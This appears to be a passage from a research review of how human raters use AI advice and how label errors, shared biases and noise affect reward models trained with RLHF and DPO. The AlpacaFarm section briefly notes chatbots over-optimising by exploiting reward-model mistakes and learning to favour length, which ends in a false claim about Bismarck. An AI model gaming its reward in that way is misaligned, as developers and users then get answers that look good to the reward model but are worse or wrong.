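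The effort required did affect participants' work, though. They rejected fewer of the AI's figures when Beck and colleagues made them enter the correct figure for each one they rejected. Making errors easier to correct may therefore matter more than offering a small reward for finding them.

### People who knew their own accuracy

Knowing how accurate their own judgement is should help people more when they can rely on something better. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested this by showing 732 people 160 photographs and asking how likely it was that each person shown was over 21. They randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

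Without the AI, 79.5% of people were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 points. Accuracy was 65.5% without the AI's estimates and 6.9 points higher with them.

Caplin and colleagues measured each person's accuracy and calibration on photographs without AI estimates, then measured how much AI help improved their performance on other photographs. Among equally accurate people, those with calibration one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more from the AI. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. Without the AI, better calibration made no clear difference to accuracy.

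The likely reason is that overconfident people ignored good advice. In an online appendix, Caplin and colleagues split the results by whether the AI was right. When it was right, people who were more overconfident by one standard deviation (measured as confidence minus accuracy) gained 2.5 points less from its help. When it was wrong, more overconfident people seemed to be misled less often, but this could be chance.

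The researchers also estimated what would happen if everyone's confidence matched their accuracy. They compared the accuracy of people at the 75th and 25th percentiles:

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual calibration | 5.84 points | 3.86 points |
| Perfect calibration | 5.80 points | 2.30 points |

AI help reduced the gap in accuracy between people by 34%. If everyone were perfectly calibrated, it would reduce the gap by 61%, because less accurate people also tended to be worse calibrated. These figures don't measure changes in average accuracy. Caplin and colleagues estimated them with a statistical model and didn't change anyone's calibration.

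It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from knowing one's own accuracy and how much from being less confident. Most people were overconfident, so someone with better calibration was usually just less confident than others of the same ability. The AI did better than nearly everyone, so most people would have gained by following it more often, whether or not they knew their own accuracy. Of those who saw its estimates, 68% did worse than if they had copied them. There were too few underconfident people to check whether they also gained less than well-calibrated people.

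*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), by one of the researchers on the photograph experiment, found a similar pattern among 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without AI. AI help improved their accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average, from 90.1%. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more. But this result was not statistically significant in several of Martin's checks, including one that measured calibration separately at different levels of confidence.

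### Deferring on the right items

Suppose a rater makes 100 judgements and can see an AI's verdict on each. Sixty of the judgements are about facts, such as dates, and forty are about whether an answer follows the user's instructions.

| Who decides | 60 factual items | 40 instruction items | Total correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater on everything | 42 | 32 | 74 |
| AI on everything | 54 | 24 | 78 |
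| AI on facts, rater on instructions | 54 | 32 | 86 |
| Rater on facts, AI on instructions | 42 | 24 | 66 |

If the rater thinks he is right on 95% of both types, he will never defer and will get 74 right. If he learns only that he is right on 74 items overall and the AI on 78, he may defer on everything and get 78. To reach 86, he has to know his own accuracy on each type (70% on factual items and 80% on instruction items) and the AI's (90% and 60%).

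If the rater defers to the AI on the wrong items, he does worse than if he always or never deferred. He could make this mistake if he is confident about dates because they feel familiar but finds instructions confusing. Knowing his own error rate on each type of item could correct this, but only if he also knows how accurate the AI is on each type.

Self-knowledge can therefore improve the final label without making the rater a better judge. A rater who works alone and has to label every item can't benefit in this way.

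### Feedback combined with AI advice

Jain and colleagues, Beck and colleagues, Caplin and colleagues, and Martin did not test the effect of telling people their past error rates. Caplin and colleagues deliberately gave no feedback on the photographs, even in the practice rounds.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, came closer. They asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. In one experiment without AI help, some participants saw the correct answer after each prediction and learned whether they were over- or underconfident. They later saw a summary of their accuracy and average confidence.

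This feedback brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. Asking people to consider why they might be wrong did too, but they found it more mentally demanding. Ma and colleagues don't report the same improvement for a third group, who could bet coins worth real money on their predictions.

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues found that calibrating people's confidence improved their decisions when they worked with an AI. People rejected its correct suggestions less often, but they didn't get better at rejecting its wrong ones. Calibration would therefore help when the AI is usually right, but it would help much less on sentences like the 280 that Jain and colleagues gave to people because the AI was often wrong on them.

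This is some of the best evidence that calibration can lead to better decisions, but it doesn't show that an error rate alone would be enough, since Ma and colleagues' feedback also included correct answers. People's incomes, like the ages in the photographs, are matters of fact. Many preference items have no factual answer, and Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. If a rater defers to an AI on which of two answers he prefers, the developer gets the AI's guess instead of his preference. The rater could still use the AI to find evidence on whether each answer is true, then decide for himself which is better.

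## What wrong labels do to a reward model

If feedback makes raters more accurate, how much the developer gains depends on how many labels there are and whether raters make the same mistakes or different ones.

### The value of a more accurate label

Suppose careful raters would choose A over B with probability p, but lapses reverse a share e of the labels at random. The developer then sees A chosen with probability

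(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

Random errors at a rate of e therefore pull every preference towards 50%, multiplying its distance from 50% by 1 − 2e. If careful raters would choose A 60% of the time, a 30% error rate lowers this to 54%, and a 25% error rate lowers it to 55%.

Cutting errors from 30% to 25% raises the factor from 0.4 to 0.5, which makes the visible preference 1.25 times as large. Chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so when the two answers are close, the less accurate raters would need 1.25², or about 1.56, times as many labels to show the preference equally clearly. When nearly every careful rater would choose A, the less accurate raters would need 1.75 times as many.

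The same five-point improvement is worth more when raters are less accurate to begin with:

| Error rate before and after | Factor before and after | Equivalent increase in labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% to 35% | 0.2 to 0.3 | 2.25 times |
| 30% to 25% | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.56 times |
| 20% to 15% | 0.6 to 0.7 | 1.36 times |
| 10% to 5% | 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.27 times |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a similar rule for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the chatbot falls short of the best possible one by at most an amount proportional to

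1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n)

where n is the number of labels and d the number of quantities the chatbot has to learn. To keep this limit the same, n has to grow with 1/(1 − 2e)².

Their training method also corrects for errors if the developer knows how common they are. In place of the usual penalty for each label, it uses

((1 − e) × penalty for the recorded choice − e × penalty for the opposite choice) / (1 − 2e)

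which on average equals the penalty from error-free labels. A developer who has measured raters' error rates can therefore use them in training without ever showing them to the raters. But the correction can't restore the information that the errors destroyed, so the developer still needs more labels. Only better judgements would reduce that need.

Random errors also shrink the differences between rewards. If a quarter of labels are wrong and the reward model matches the resulting label frequencies exactly, a true difference in reward of 1 becomes 0.47, and a difference of 5 becomes 1.08. The order of the answers doesn't change as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward with the right order is enough to improve a chatbot, though not necessarily to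 make it as good as it could be.

### Diminishing returns from accuracy

An advantage equivalent to having 1.56 times as many labels may matter little to a developer who already has plenty. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how much label errors reduce a trained model's performance. They treated a large reward model's preferences as the correct labels, corrupted them to varying degrees, and trained a small language model on them. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat the untrained model's.

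When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little even with 45% of labels wrong. Based on these figures, cutting the error rate from 30% to 25% would raise the win rate by less than about five points.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with half its labels replaced at random scored 75.7% on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 84.3% for one trained on the original labels. Random labels are right about half the time, so roughly a quarter of all the labels were wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from error-free ones. Performance followed the same mathematical trend, but less tightly, perhaps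 because the errors take more comparisons to average out.

### Raters who defended an answer they had rejected

These experiments simulate errors, while *Aligning to Illusions* tests how well people know their own choices. Wenbin Wu, of Cambridge Judge Business School, had 50 people on Prolific each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with one answer, labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why it was better. In four cases per person, it was actually the answer they had rejected.

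Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants pointed out none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed a different answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

| What people wrote after a swap | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said it was the wrong answer | 18 | 9% |
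| Gave a reason that fitted the answer they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Gave a reason too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

The second row suggests that many people had a real preference and remembered part of the reason for it, even though they didn't notice the swap. Only 21% of the explanations clearly defended the rejected answer. Some people may have noticed a swap and said nothing. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described them in a questionnaire afterwards, although they hadn't objected to any.

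Wu's experiment shows that a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a rater judged carefully. If a developer asks a rater to explain an old mistake, the rater may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with it. The experiment doesn't show that people were overconfident, because Wu didn't ask them how accurate they thought they were. People didn't point out 91% of the swaps, but that figure isn't an error rate, and ordinary labelling platforms don't swap people's choices.

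### How accuracy can hide the damage

Wu also trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. Wu randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of the training labels, then tested the models on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

One measure was the margin, the average amount by which a model scored the human-preferred answer above the other. The smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. The formula above predicts that the margin will halve at 25% if differences in reward are small, and at a lower percentage if they are large.

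Pairwise accuracy fell much more slowly. This is the share of test pairs on which the model scores the human-preferred answer higher. The table shows the results for the smaller model. The last column is calculated by assuming that accuracy at 50% corruption was exactly at chance.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% |
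| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

Wu calls accuracy "virtually unchanged", which is fair at 10% but less so at 30%, where the model lost a quarter of its accuracy above chance. A developer who measures 63% accuracy can't tell from that figure that cleaner labels would have given 67%.

Accuracy is insensitive partly because it ignores how far apart the scores are. A model is counted as correct whether it scores the right answer higher by 0.01 or by 3. Errors in the test labels also hide some of the fall in accuracy. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, a drop of 7.5 points in true accuracy will show up as only 4.5.

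A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful, though, because halving every difference in reward wouldn't change the order of the answers. Wu therefore had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 new answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with a model trained on uncorrupted labels. The uncorrupted model's choices beat a random answer by 0.335 points. This gain shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50%.

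The result at 50% was inevitable, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The decline at lower rates matters more in practice, and it did not show up in the corrupted models' own scores. Those scores kept rising for the chosen answers as the number of answers to choose from grew, which happens with any scoring rule because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four.

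The harm also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs closest in quality, both models lost nearly all their signal, but swapping the 30% with the clearest difference did little harm. This seems alarming because raters are most likely to mislabel close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise describes disagreement as concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts.

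However, Wu reversed the label on every close pair, which teaches the model the opposite of the truth, whereas a rater who can't tell two answers apart will guess and be right half the time. Gao and colleagues tested something more like guessing, with errors that became more common as answers got closer in quality, and found about the same harm as from errors spread evenly. Errors on close pairs are probably dangerous when the labels are consistently reversed.

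### Noise that made simulated raters more human

Researchers had noticed earlier that errors affect more than accuracy. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used language models to simulate raters so that experiments would cost less. It found that simulated raters could agree with people and still train chatbots in an unrealistic way.

When the reward model was trained on labels from real people, optimising a chatbot for higher reward first improved its answers and then made them worse. This over-optimisation happens because the chatbot starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. When the labels came from a single GPT-4 prompt, the answers kept improving, even though GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

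The GPT-4 labels were too consistent. A person disagreed with the majority of three others on 35% of pairs, but repeated GPT-4 labels disagreed on only 10%. Dubois and colleagues raised the disagreement rate to 26% by using 13 different simulated raters, but the chatbot kept improving. It over-optimised as it had with human labels only when they also flipped labels at random. They tested flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and 25% was the lowest that reproduced the over-optimisation.

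Flipping labels made the simulation more realistic but its labels less useful. Dubois and colleagues trained chatbots on different labels and had crowd workers compare the answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

| Labels used in training | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Human | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (the chatbot before this training) | 44% |
| 13 simulated raters with 25% flipped | 43% |

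The human labels gave the best result even though people were far less consistent than GPT-4, so a developer shouldn't judge feedback only by whether raters agree more afterwards. The human labels had an advantage, though, because the same crowd workers provided them and judged the results. The chatbot had learned what these particular people liked, including any tastes that had little to do with quality.

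### Mistakes that more labels can't fix

For example, the crowd workers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and an answer with a list 69% of the time. After the chatbot was trained on their labels, its average answer grew from 278 to 683 characters. It had originally answered a question about who made Berlin with one sentence crediting the German people. After the training, it wrote a paragraph of history that wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor.

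Longer answers are often more informative, so preferring them isn't always a mistake. But when it is a mistake, raters tend to share it, so more labels don't help. Suppose A is the better answer and B is longer. The table shows the chance that a majority of independent labels favours A.

| Number of labels | 30% of raters choose B | 60% of raters choose B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
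| 101 | Over 99% | 2% |

Extra labels correct the error if 30% of raters pick the wrong answer by mistake, but they make the developer more certain of the wrong answer if length sways 60% of raters toward it. In the earlier formula, e is above 50% on this kind of item, so 1 − 2e is negative and the preference reverses.

Two raters with the same overall error rate can affect a reward model differently. Suppose one rater mislabels 25% of every kind of item. Another mislabels 70% of the items where the longer answer is worse, which make up a quarter of the total, and 10% of the rest, so the average is also 25%. A reward model trained on the first rater's labels learns to rank answers correctly, but slowly, while one trained on the second rater's labels learns to reward length.

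Nishimori and colleagues argue that one-sided errors are equivalent to random ones, and give the example of a rater who always favours GPT-4's answers over those of an older model. This is true of a habit such as choosing whichever answer comes first, because the reward model can't learn anything from the order of the answers, which is random. But if the reward model can recognise GPT-4's style, the errors are not equivalent to random ones, because the model will learn to reward that style.

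Even random errors may make a reward model rely more on length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. It isn't clear why, since random swaps don't favour long answers. Perhaps length is a simple enough pattern for the model to learn even when the errors obscure subtler ones.

Raters might also share errors because they share working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that raters under prolonged stress may come to favour answers that immediately validate the user's feelings. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no new data. The evidence it cites on stress comes mostly from content moderators and safety labellers, and it acknowledges that direct evidence about preference raters is limited.

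The paper shows how a small shared shift could grow. Suppose a fifth of labels come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating answer. If raters would otherwise split evenly, the validating answer's share of choices rises from 50% to 53%, however many labels the developer collects. A reward model that fits this share exactly will score the validating answer 0.12 higher.

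Training a chatbot usually includes a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength λ, the shift multiplies the odds of the validating answer relative to the other by e^(0.12/λ) in the ideal case. If λ were 0.1, for example, the odds would be multiplied by about 3.3.

Shared conditions also reduce how much the developer learns from a large workforce. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group, they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. The paper's figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation for preference raters.

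Feedback can correct a shared mistake only if the gold labels don't contain it. Suppose that when the longer answer is worse, a rater and the people who wrote the gold labels each wrongly choose it 70% of the time. If their choices on these items are independent, they agree on 58% of them, so the rater's measured error rate is 42%. If he then learned to ignore length and got every item right, he would agree with only 30% of the gold labels. His measured error rate would rise to 70%, which would encourage him to favor longer answers again.

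A developer can avoid this by constructing some of the test items, for example by copying a good answer, adding a factual error to the copy, and making it longer. The gold label then doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, though these items might be easier or more artificial than the rater's normal work.

### The outcome a feedback trial should measure

A trial of error-rate feedback should ultimately measure the quality of the answers selected by reward models trained on the raters' labels. The developer would give a random half of the raters this feedback, have both halves label the same pairs, and train a separate reward model on each half's labels. Each model would then pick the best of, say, 64 new answers to each prompt. Independent judges would compare the two picks without knowing which model chose which.

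The judges should check facts and come from outside the pool of raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that a test based on labels from the same raters can't reveal a bias they all share. Pairwise accuracy on such labels would miss that bias, and it is also insensitive to the damage in Wu's experiment. The developer should also train each reward model several times, since results vary between training runs.

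The difference in this outcome may be small. If feedback cut errors from 30% to 25%, the two reward models would often pick equally good answers. If the feedback group's picks won 52.5% of comparisons, it would take about 3,100 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. At a 55% win rate, about 800 would be enough.

The trial should therefore also measure raters' accuracy on constructed items, and report it separately for close pairs and for pairs where the longer or more confident answer is worse. This would show whether feedback changed raters' judgements even if the effect on the selected answers is too small to detect. If accuracy improved only on easy items, the reward model would improve little, because raters already make few errors on those.
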